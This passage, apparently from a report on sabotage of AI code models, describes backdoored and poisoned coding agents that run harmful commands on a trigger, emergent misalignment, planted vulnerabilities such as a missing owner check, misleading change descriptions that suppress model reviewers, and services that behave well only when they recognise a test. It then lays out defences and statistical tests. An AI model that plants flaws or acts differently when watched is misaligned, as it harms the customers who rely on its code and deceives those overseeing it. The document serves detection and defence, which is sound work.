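Prince Chaddha, at another security company, gave the October demonstration, and ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes it in more detail. Abliterated models are copies of open models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Many people download them without checking who made them. Chaddha fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 500 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones. When connected to Codex, the model behaved normally until a certain phrase appeared in the user's message, and then ran a command that stole passwords from the project.

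The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts that contained the phrase, and the model responded correctly to all 50 that did not. The final training run cost about $8, and the whole project less than $50. For a smaller model with a simpler task, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough to make the backdoor work 75% to 98% of the time. Chaddha's payload was a command, so his results do not show that the same effort would produce convincing flawed code.

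People who alter a downloaded model cannot change the original, so they have to persuade others to use their version. A provider doesn't have this problem, because its customers already use its model and receive any new weights automatically. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, but also argued that nobody has a reliable way to find such poisoning.

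### Microsoft's work on coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published several pieces on backdoored agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of those researchers also worked with a team from Northeastern University on a detailed experiment, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and publishes the fine-tuned model, but then has no control over who uses it.

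Researchers fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. In the poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a file, and the agent responded with a harmful command. One command deleted the project, another leaked everything the developer typed at the command line, and the third let an attacker connect to the computer. The training set also included each poisoned task without the trigger or the harmful command.

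The team tested the models on tasks like those in the training set and then on five popular public projects that the models had not trained on. This second test changed the picture:

- With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, or fewer, the leak command, the only one tested at these doses, never worked in the new projects.
- With one for every four, the three commands worked 33% to 63% of the time.
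- With one for every two, they worked 84% to 95% of the time.

On familiar tasks, the rates were already 86% to 100% at the middle dose. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly in its maker's tests and fail half the time elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about Mada and Chaddha's perfect scores, since their test prompts closely resembled their training data.

The fine-tuning that added the backdoor also lowered both models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the larger one from 54.3% to 47.4%. The team then used reinforcement learning on clean tasks to recover the lost performance. The smaller model rose to 40.9%, but the larger one stayed at 47.3%. Much of the larger model's remaining loss came from tasks that ran out of time. When those tasks were excluded, it scored within about a point of the original.

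On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, the smaller model ended up scoring 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the original. This comparison makes the attack look better than it was, because the original had not received the extra training. The higher score would still help an attacker attract users, who compare scores rather than training histories. The repair did not weaken the backdoor, whose success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger.

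The attack depended on training the models to mention the trigger and the harmful command in their reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they act. When Syros and colleagues left these remarks out of the training data, success in new projects fell to 1% or less. Someone who read the agent's reasoning could therefore have seen the attack. However, Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

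The researchers also tied the backdoor to one coding tool, so that the model ran the command only if both the trigger and a feature that Claude Code offers were present. With both present, the smaller model ran the command in 62.8% of tests and the larger in 95.0%. When the researchers removed the feature or used a different tool, the rate was zero. A security team that tests a model in its own test program, without the tool its developers use, could miss such a backdoor even if the team knew the trigger.

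*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Microsoft technique, called Lazarus, that needs no retraining. An attacker can edit fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which adds that advanced AI agents can spot such unusual edits. An insider who can write to the stored weights may therefore need neither a training set nor much computing time.

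Like Chaddha, Microsoft's researchers made agents run commands. Their work is strong evidence that a backdoor can be reliable and selective in modern coding tools, but the evidence that fine-tuning can make a model write vulnerable code comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents* and from less fully documented demonstrations such as Paxton-Fear's.

### When training on bad code shows elsewhere

Training a model to write insecure code can have a side effect that reveals the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples that contained only programming. In each example, an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and did not mention the problem.

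The model then gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code, such as dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody had trained the model to answer that way.

In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of insecure code, but the users asked for it to use in a security class. The model did not develop the wider problem. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who harms users, and it kept acting that way on other subjects.

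This sign almost disappears when a model is trained to write insecure code only in the presence of a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained such a version, and without the trigger it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time. With the trigger, it gave them more often than the model that wrote insecure code everywhere. Ordinary conversation is therefore a poor test for a backdoored model. Even a customer whose own projects supply the trigger might not notice the misalignment, since few developers ask a coding agent questions unrelated to their code.

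Instead of training a trigger into the weights, a provider could train a model that always writes flawed code and route only selected accounts to it. Those customers could see strange answers in ordinary conversation, an effect called emergent misalignment, so this method might be easier to notice than a trained trigger. But emergent misalignment, like a general decline, can also come from careless training.

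### The three methods compared

Fine-tuning leaves an altered model file that someone could examine, but only if they can get hold of it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out, in defence of open models, that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Customers can therefore avoid altered copies by checking that the hash matches the original release. API customers have no file to check. Even for open models, the hash doesn't help if the original release already had a backdoor.

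A provider could also combine methods by fine-tuning a model to insert flaws in its code when it sees an obscure phrase, then adding that phrase to the system prompt for chosen accounts. The prompt would contain no harmful instruction, and a copy of the weights would behave normally for anyone who didn't know the phrase.

| | Hidden instructions | Response rewriting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
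| **Access needed** | The system prompt, the coding tool, an intermediary or a downloaded model's chat template | Any point between the model and the customer, including the provider's own filters | The weights, or some of the data that the company trains on |
| **Precision** | Can target an account or a topic, but the model may not follow the instruction | Can target an account and change a single line | Responds only to what is in the prompt, unless the provider also chooses which accounts get the altered model; may fail in unfamiliar projects |
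| **Ease of reversal** | Very easy: delete the text before the next request | Very easy: stop editing | Easy for a hosted model if the provider kept the old weights; impossible for copies that people have already downloaded |
| **Evidence left** | Text in the operator's records or a downloaded template, and sometimes extra tokens on the bill | The altered code, plus the original if the provider kept it; signed responses can expose a router but not the provider | Altered weights, and perhaps training data and logs; customers of a hosted model can see none of these |

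## Why reviewers and scanners miss planted flaws

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights, its system prompt or the provider's logs, but they can read every line of code it sends them. Even so, they can easily miss a flaw in that code, and if they find one, they can seldom tell whether someone planted it.

### A notes service with one missing check

Suppose a company asks a model for a small web service that stores employees' private notes. Each note has a number, and the browser uses that number to request it. A sound version of the function that fetches a note might look like this:

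```python
def get_note(note_id, user):
    note = notes.find(note_id)
    if note is None or note.owner_id != user.id:
        return not_found()
    return note
```

The line that begins with `if` stops the request when no such note exists, and also when the note belongs to someone else. A flawed version differs only in that line:

```python
    if note is None:
```

Now any logged-in employee can read everyone's notes by changing the number in the web address. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

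A developer would probably test that Alice can save a note and read it back, that a request for a missing note returns an error, and that a visitor who hasn't logged in gets nothing. The flawed service passes all these tests, as long as it checks logins before it calls this function. It would fail only a test in which Bob logs in and asks for Alice's note. Few people write that test unless they have already thought of the problem. If a coding agent writes both the code and the tests, it may leave out this test for the same reason it left out the check.

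In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 186 security-sensitive feature requests from real software projects. Of the solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. The experiment used older models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, but newer models show a similar gap between working and secure code.

A reviewer who spots the flaw in the notes service will probably take it for a mistake. The shorter line is valid code and still handles an error, so it looks as if the programmer remembered to handle missing notes but forgot about notes that belong to other people. It contains no strange web address or unexplained function that would suggest someone planted the flaw.

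### Other forms of planted flaw

A weak default is a setting that works but protects too little, such as an outdated way of storing passwords or a login session that never expires. Many weak defaults were once normal practice and still appear in old tutorials, so a model could easily have learned them by accident.

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made software written by other people. A model could add an unsafe dependency, such as an old version of a package with a known weakness or an obscure package that an attacker controls. The generated code might then be sound apart from one name and version number in a list. Checking that list is a lot of work because packages rely on other packages. Installing an average package from npm, the main public collection for JavaScript, means implicitly trusting 79 others, according to research that Andročec (2026) cites in *The Effect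 of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*.

An unneeded network call sends data to a server that the program has no reason to contact. Legitimate programs often send error reports and usage statistics, so the call alone is weak evidence of a planted flaw, but a firewall can record the traffic. The missing owner check produces nothing unusual for a firewall to record until someone exploits it, and even then each request looks like an ordinary request for a note.

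### How often models make these mistakes by accident

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Google Gemini models on 200 coding tasks, each designed to expose a particular flaw. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). An earlier generation of models wrote working code only 44% to 61% of the time, so the models had become much better at programming without becoming equally good at security.

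Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, paid for the study, though Kabanov's organisation controlled the tests and conclusions. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers. Either way, most of the working code was insecure.

Veracode (2026), which also sells security tools, reported somewhat better results in October. It gave 18 models ordinary programming requests that didn't mention security and checked the code for four types of flaw. On average, the models avoided the flaw in 62% of tasks, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the highest score, 73%. The pass rates for each type of flaw, which Vonk (2026) gives in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, varied far more than the average suggests:

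| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Log injection lets an attacker write false entries into a program's records. Vonk argues that models do badly at preventing it because no single safe function does so. A programmer has to follow the user's input through the whole program, and a reviewer would have to do the same to find many planted flaws.

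Vonk could not fully reconcile Veracode's figures. The four pass rates average 50.4%, below 62%, and Veracode had not published the weighting that might explain the difference. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding stronger models. Java programs passed only 31% of the time, which Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes to old, insecure code in the models' training data.

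Both studies used tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make, so their figures overstate how often ordinary code is flawed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public repositories, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out anything the detection tool missed.

### Why accidents hide intent

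This error rate makes planted flaws hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a provider is sabotaging the company's code at 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a sabotaged model would always leave out the owner check, while an unsabotaged one would leave it out 38% of the time, Veracode's average failure rate. Finding one missing check then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which raises the chance to only about 1 in 3,800.

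Five missing checks in five separate programs would raise it to about 1 in 80 if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that misunderstands one task is likely to misunderstand similar ones. To get stronger evidence, the investigator would have to test the model repeatedly under controlled conditions.

Signs that the model could have avoided the flaw don't prove intent either. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. This appears to be a common kind of error in these models, though it might look like sabotage in a human programmer.

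### Eight true alerts in 2,008

Planted flaws are also likely to be rare, which makes even a good scanner's alerts hard to use. Suppose a large company makes 100,000 changes to its code in a year, and 10 of them contain planted flaws. If its scanner catches 80% of the planted flaws and flags 2% of the other changes, it will flag 8 changes with planted flaws and about 2,000 without them.

- Alerts on planted flaws: 10 × 0.80 = 8
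- Alerts on other changes: 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000
- Share of alerts that concern planted flaws: 8 / 2,008 ≈ 0.4%

If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the company will need about 1,000 hours to investigate them all, and only eight will concern planted flaws. A scanner that caught all ten planted flaws would barely change the proportion, since they would account for only 10 of 2,010 alerts. The original scanner would have to flag only about one in 12,500 of the other changes for half its alerts to concern planted flaws.

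Many of the other 2,000 alerts may point to accidental flaws worth fixing, and a company that only wants safe code can fix them all without asking who caused them. But the scanner will have missed two of the ten planted flaws, and an attacker may need only one. If the scanner has an 80% chance of catching each flaw independently, it has only an 11% chance of catching all ten. A company that treats the eight it finds as ordinary bugs will also keep buying code from whoever planted them.

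The real false-alarm rate may be higher than 2%. Andročec had Claude Code and Codex write 400 small web applications and ran a fixed set of scanners on them. After he set aside 832 probable false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, or about 17 per application, and he did not confirm that any of them was exploitable. He scanned whole applications rather than single changes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 2% rate, but a reviewer of such applications would rarely see a report with no findings.

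### Human review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It wrote a user's email address and password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly.

Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the use of MD5. The reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake. Another reviewer explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

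In a separate group of 41 who were told to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the use of MD5. Other groups received the same instruction and a security checklist but did no better, even when every item was relevant to the code.

The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and a team that knows its own product might do better. But both flaws were visible in the text, and the missing owner check is probably harder to find because a reviewer has to notice that a condition is absent. People may also read a model's code less carefully than a colleague's. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

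### Static analysis

Static analysis checks source code against a set of rules. Some rules flag a dangerous function or an outdated method such as MD5. Others trace a user's input through the program and raise an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command, without passing a safety check.

These rules work best on flaws with a recognisable form. The flawed notes function lets Bob read Alice's notes, which he has no right to do, but it makes no dangerous call and can pass the note's number to the database safely. A general-purpose scanner has no information about who should read what. A team could write its own rule that every function fetching a note must compare the owner with the user, but most developers leave their scanners on the default settings, according to research that Andročec cites.

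A scanner may report no problems because of its own limits, even when the code is flawed. In Andročec's experiment, static tools produced an average of 7.3 findings for each JavaScript application and 7.0 for each Python application, but only 0.6 for each PHP application. The PHP code was not necessarily safer, because the specialised PHP scanner produced just four findings in 60 applications and no tool checked the PHP packages for known weaknesses. Package checkers look up packages in lists of published problems, so they can't flag a malicious package that nobody has reported.

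An attacker can also disguise planted flaws so that both static analysers and model-based checks miss them, as Yan, Wang and colleagues showed in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024).

### Review by another model

Early model reviewers were very poor at finding flaws. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025), Amro and Alalfi tested a preview of GitHub's automatic reviewer on seven collections of code with hundreds of known flaws. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments in all, mostly about spelling and style. It reviewed 878 files of a deliberately flawed version of Wireshark, a network analysis program, without commenting.

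Newer models are far better at finding flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high severity. This shows that models can find serious flaws in mature software, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. False alarms also remain a problem. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, says in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools did better than expected on complex vulnerabilities, but that AI-generated bug reports include "a lot of junk".

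Shahriar and colleagues tested whether the text accompanying a piece of code could change a model's verdict on it. They gave eight models the same code in three programming languages and changed only that text. One version might attribute the code to a senior security engineer and another to a newly hired junior developer. Others changed the wording of the task or supplied an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable".

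All eight models responded differently to the reassuring and alarming versions. On the researchers' measure of this gap, the wording of the task had the largest average effect, at 33.2%, compared with 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The effects were generally 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that a model can find only by working out what the code means, which would include a missing owner check.

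Alarming text made the models call more code vulnerable, whether or not it was, without making them better at finding flaws. They often couldn't identify the real flaw in code they had newly called vulnerable. A company that tells its reviewing model to be suspicious may therefore get more true alerts and more false ones in about the same proportion. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning, so a reviewer allowed to reason at greater length might be harder to sway.

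In a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues used misleading information about a code change to suppress up to 97% of the detections a model had previously made. Instructions to ignore such information did not stop the attack. A coding agent often writes the description of its own change, so whoever controls the agent's responses can supply both a planted flaw and a reassuring account of it. A customer could remove the description, the author's name and any earlier verdict before the review, but would still have to word the review request, and wording had the largest effect.

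### Reviewing with an attacker in mind

In threat-based review, the team first lists what an attacker would want to do and then looks for the code that prevents it. For the notes service, one threat is that an employee reads a colleague's notes, so the reviewer looks for the code that compares the note's owner with the user. If there is none, the reviewer has found the flaw.

This method can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the company's 100,000 changes affect logins, permissions, payments or other sensitive functions, and that all ten planted flaws are among them. If the company investigates only the scanner's alerts on those 5,000 changes, it will have about 100 false alarms and the same eight true ones. About 7% of the alerts will then concern planted flaws, compared with 0.4% before. But the result depends on guessing correctly where an attacker would plant flaws, and an attacker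 who knows which parts of the code get careful review can choose a different part.

Kabanov tested a version of this method that the models carried out themselves. Requiring a model to list threats before writing the code raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and about half the answers were still broken or insecure. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

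An easier option is to put security requirements in the original request. Kabanov found that a general reminder to follow good practice improved results by only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in existing projects. Andročec had more success with a paragraph that named specific protections, including one against IDOR. This reduced scanner findings by about a third with both Claude Code and Codex, but it also roughly doubled the number of packages the applications relied on directly, which gave reviewers more outside code to check.

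All these instructions help an honest model avoid accidents. They offer much less protection against a provider that wants to plant flaws, because the provider can make its model ignore them or leave a threat off the list. The customer should therefore write the list, or at least get it from another supplier. Forgetfulness is also a less convincing explanation for a missing owner check if the customer explicitly asked for one, although Kabanov's results show that it is still possible.

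### Attacking the running program

A tester can also run the program and attack it. For the notes service, the tester creates accounts for Alice and Bob, saves a note as Alice, and requests it as Bob. If Bob receives the note, the service has the flaw, no matter how innocent the code looks or how it was described. This result is far more reliable than most scanner alerts, because the tester has seen one user read another's data.

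Researchers have used this method on generated programs, including apps written by the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder. In the BaxBench benchmark, which Andročec describes, roughly half the server programs that worked correctly were still exploitable.

Automatic attack tools don't necessarily test whether one user can read another's note. Andročec's tools inspected web traffic passively, looked for common server problems and tried SQL injection, none of which checks for this. Someone has to tell the testing program which users should have access to which records. It can then try every forbidden combination after each change to the code.

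Tests can find a flaw only if they create the conditions that expose it, so someone still has to read the code to find the others. If a login page accepts a secret second password that is long enough, any practical number of random guesses will almost certainly miss it. A weakness that appears only after a certain date won't show up in tests run before then. Predictable reset codes may look random to a tester who sees only a few.

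### A second, independent model

A company can also ask a model from another provider to check the code. If this check has the same error rates as the one in the earlier example, the two make independent mistakes, and both must flag the code before anyone investigates, the eight true alerts fall to about 6.4 and the 2,000 others to about 40. Roughly one alert in seven then concerns a planted flaw, up from one in 251. But the two checks together miss 3.6 of the ten planted flaws, compared with two before.

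Different models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public code. In Veracode's results, many models do well on SQL injection and badly on log injection, which suggests that they share weaknesses. A flaw that is hard for one model to recognise may therefore be hard for another.

Similar problems affect McDanel's proposal that several models write the same program and score one another's versions. The method favours typical code, which can be insecure. About seven in eight programs fail on log injection, so a vote among models would usually favour the flaw. The method also depends on the models having different origins, so that they don't all contain the same hidden behaviour. In the notes service, the shortened `if` line is ordinary code to which other models would assign a fairly high probability, so its score might not reveal the flaw.

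Comparing what the programs do may work better than comparing their text. A company could have two models write the notes service, send both versions the same requests, and investigate wherever the responses differ. If one version gives Bob the note and the other returns an error, a developer can see at once which is wrong. This method misses the flaw if both versions lack the owner check or if nobody sends Bob's request. It is also expensive for anything larger than a small component.

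The company must also access the two models by separate routes. If it uses one router for both, a dishonest router operator could alter both the code and the review. Two products with different names may also be fine-tuned from the same open-weight model and share a backdoor.

### Limiting what the program can reach

A company can reduce the harm from undetected flaws by restricting the program while it runs. It can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of servers. It can also give the program a database account that reads only the tables it needs, and keep passwords for other systems off the machine.

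Some databases can enforce ownership themselves. The company sets a rule that a query returns only notes belonging to the current user, and the database applies it to every request. When Bob asks for Alice's note, the database finds no matching record, and the flawed function returns an error even though its own check is missing. The rule works equally well whether someone planted the flaw or the model made a mistake.

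Without that ownership rule, the other restrictions would do little to protect the notes service. The program needs access to the notes and must send them to users, so Bob can steal Alice's note through an approved connection. An hourly limit on how many notes one account can open would slow him down, but it wouldn't stop him from reading a particular note. None of these restrictions would stop an attacker who guesses a predictable password-reset code, because the attacker logs in as the real user and gets that user's access.

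The company also has to control the restrictions itself. Coding agents can write database rules and firewall settings as well as application code. If the same agent writes both the settings and the code, one missing line in the settings can remove the protection against a missing line in the code.

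## Testing a code model from outside

A single flawed program is weak evidence of sabotage, but a customer can have a service write hundreds of programs under controlled conditions and look for a pattern. This is a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even on a hosted service whose weights and system prompt the customer can't see.

### The paired-prompt test

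Suppose a company called Alder Bank suspects that a service writes weaker code for it than for other customers. The bank can check with a paired-prompt test, which repeats the same task and changes one detail, in this case the customer's name.

1. The bank chooses its coding tasks, such as the notes service, and decides which attacks it will try on each program before it has seen any code.
2. It writes each task in two versions. One names Alder Bank and the other names an invented bank, and everything else is identical.
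3. It sends each version many times, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and may write sound code once and flawed code the next time.
4. It runs every program and attacks it. For the notes service, the test logs in as Bob and asks for Alice's note.
5. It compares the share of flawed programs in the two groups.

The bank should put its name wherever real requests would contain it, which may be in a folder path rather than the question. It should also send the two versions in random order over the same days. If it tested one name on Monday and the other on Tuesday, it could mistake the effect of an overnight update to the service for an effect of the name.

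In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. For *What's in America's Code?*, the consulting firm Booz Allen used 27 conditions, including one with no description of the customer and four with deliberately harmless descriptions, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club. Any extra phrase can change what a model writes, and the harmless descriptions give a measure of that ordinary variation.

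Testers can easily change more than one detail by mistake. In some tests, Booz Allen gave the model a longer backstory. The version about a US defence contractor included security standards and the promise of a rigorous review, while the neutral version had no security guidance, so either the customer or the guidance could explain a difference in the code. For its code-auditing tasks, Booz Allen separated the two effects by using a short description that mentioned only a US federal agency.

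Refusals can also distort the comparison. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. If a model refuses the hardest tasks for one customer only, that customer's remaining programs will look safer than they should. The tester can avoid this by comparing only tasks that the model completed for both customers and reporting refusals separately.

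### How many programs the test needs

Suppose the service writes flawed code 20% of the time for the invented bank and 27% of the time for Alder Bank, which is close to a difference that CrowdStrike reported for one description. The number of programs needed in each group is approximately:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two flaw rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 20% and 27%:

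`n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.197) / 0.0049 ≈ 570`

The bank therefore needs about 570 programs for each name. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number.

CrowdStrike's study used fifty tasks with five attempts each, which makes 250 programs per description. With two groups of that size, a test would have only about a 46% chance of detecting this difference. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. With 15 programs per group, a test would reliably detect only a large jump, from 20% to about 65%, although combining results from several tasks helps. Booz Allen warns that many companies send each prompt only once when testing a model before they buy it, which measures one answer rather than the model's usual behaviour.

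The formula applies to independent samples, but answers to the same task tend to be similar. Ten attempts at each of 57 tasks therefore reveal less about the model's code in general than 570 different tasks would.

Scoring errors further increase the number of programs needed. CrowdStrike had another model rate the programs' security from 1 to 5 instead of attacking them. Measured against a person's ratings of 85 of the answers, the model was 91% accurate in judging whether code was vulnerable. If such a judge is wrong about 9% of sound programs and 9% of flawed ones, true flaw rates of 20% and 27% will be measured as 25.4% and 31.1%, and the bank will need about 960 programs per name. The customer's name might also affect the judge's ratings, so the tester should remove it before scoring.

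### False alarms from many comparisons

A tester who doesn't know what might trigger a flaw will want to try many details, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. If 27 conditions have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 27 × 0.05 = 1.35. The chance of at least one is about 75% if the comparisons are independent. With CrowdStrike's 121 descriptions, a tester should expect about six false alarms if none of the descriptions has an effect.

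One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each of the 27 must meet a threshold of about 0.19%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it doubles the sample needed to tell 20% from 27%, to about 1,140 programs per condition. It may take fewer programs to treat the first round as a search and repeat only the suspicious comparisons with new programs. A bank that cares only about its own name makes a single comparison, so it doesn't have this problem.

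Even a large, repeatable difference shows only that the detail affects the code. The cause could be a planted backdoor or a side effect of training on some other subject.

### Rare triggers

A paired-prompt test requires the tester to guess the right detail. Otherwise the only option is to send many varied prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. If one test prompt in 100,000 contains it, the chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests is:

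`1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%`

It would take about 300,000 tests to raise this chance to 95%.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the model's true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* tests is (1 − *r*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A backdoor that fires once in 100,000 prompts is well below that limit.

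The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If the trigger is Alder Bank's name in a folder path, it may appear in almost all of the bank's prompts but in none of the prompts in a public benchmark.

Planted flaws of an ordinary kind are even harder to detect, because models also write such flaws by accident. At a 20% accidental rate, 10,000 tests would produce about 2,000 flawed programs, and nobody would notice one more. The 3/*N* rule is most useful for behaviour that hardly ever happens by accident, such as sending data to an unknown server.

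### Services that recognise a test

A dishonest provider can also make its service behave well whenever it suspects a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions and send any match, or near match, to the honest model. Public benchmarks are the easiest to recognise. New tasks based on the bank's real projects, sent through its developers' usual coding tool, are much harder to tell from ordinary work. Using that tool also matters because Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that stayed inactive without a feature of one particular tool.

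Outside researchers will miss flaws that a provider plants only for selected accounts. The bank can test for such flaws by sending identical tasks from its own account and from a second one opened under another name, with a different payment card and internet connection. A difference in flaw rates would suggest that the service treats the two accounts differently.

But this test misses flaws that the provider plants only in the code for a few valuable requests, such as changes to the bank's payment system. The bank's account could receive 570 sound test programs and one flawed payment module in the same week.

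### Looking for the flaw instead of the trigger

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a program meant to detect poisoning without guessing the trigger. CodeScan uses a side effect of training. A model that has learned to write a particular flawed passage after a trigger also tends to complete that passage when given its first token, even without the trigger.

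The tester names a type of flaw and provides 20 harmless, unfinished programs that a sound model would complete securely. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20, lets the model continue each one, and repeats this with every token in a vocabulary. For most tokens, the 20 continuations differ in structure. If many of them share a structure, CodeScan extracts the common pattern and asks a second model, GPT-5 mini, whether it contains the named flaw. CodeScan ignores variable names and fixed values when comparing continuations, so two copies of a flaw match even if those details differ.

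The second model is necessary because code without planted flaws is also repetitive. For example, a model may list the months of the year after the word "month" in many programs. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, looked for repeated tokens and wrongly flagged an average of 70% of clean code models.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion weights. They had poisoned some of the models to write one of three flaws, with or without a trigger, and left others clean. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the poisoned 7-billion-weight models and recovered the right flaw in about 96% of them. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of clean models. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, that error rate would produce about 74 false alarms for each real case, so an alarm would justify investigating a model but wouldn't prove that it was poisoned.

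These are strong results for a method that needs no access to the weights, but they depend on several conditions:

- The tester has to name the right type of flaw. A scan for cross-site scripting won't find a weak password reset.
- The flaw has to be a passage that recurs. The missing owner check in the notes service is an absence, with no first token to supply, and a flaw that the model tailors to each program might not form a pattern.
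- The tester must be able to choose how the model's code begins, which some chat services may not allow.
- A full scan is large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 programs, it takes two million short completions for each type of flaw.

Yan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner, CodeScan. They looked for an amount of poisoned training data small enough for CodeScan to miss but large enough for the attack to work, and found none in the setting they tested. They then trained one model to write three different versions of the same flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the third, but mixing the versions also made the attack much less reliable. In 20 attempts with the trigger present, one version appeared in the model's first answer three times, another appeared once, and the other never appeared.

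CodeScan looks for traces of training, so it offers little protection against a provider that keeps a sound model and edits its responses for selected accounts.

### Checking which model is running

A customer can also test whether a service is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two samples of text, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates:

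`difference = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B`

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester can judge whether the result is too large to be chance by shuffling the answers between the samples many times and counting how often the shuffled samples differ as much as the real ones.

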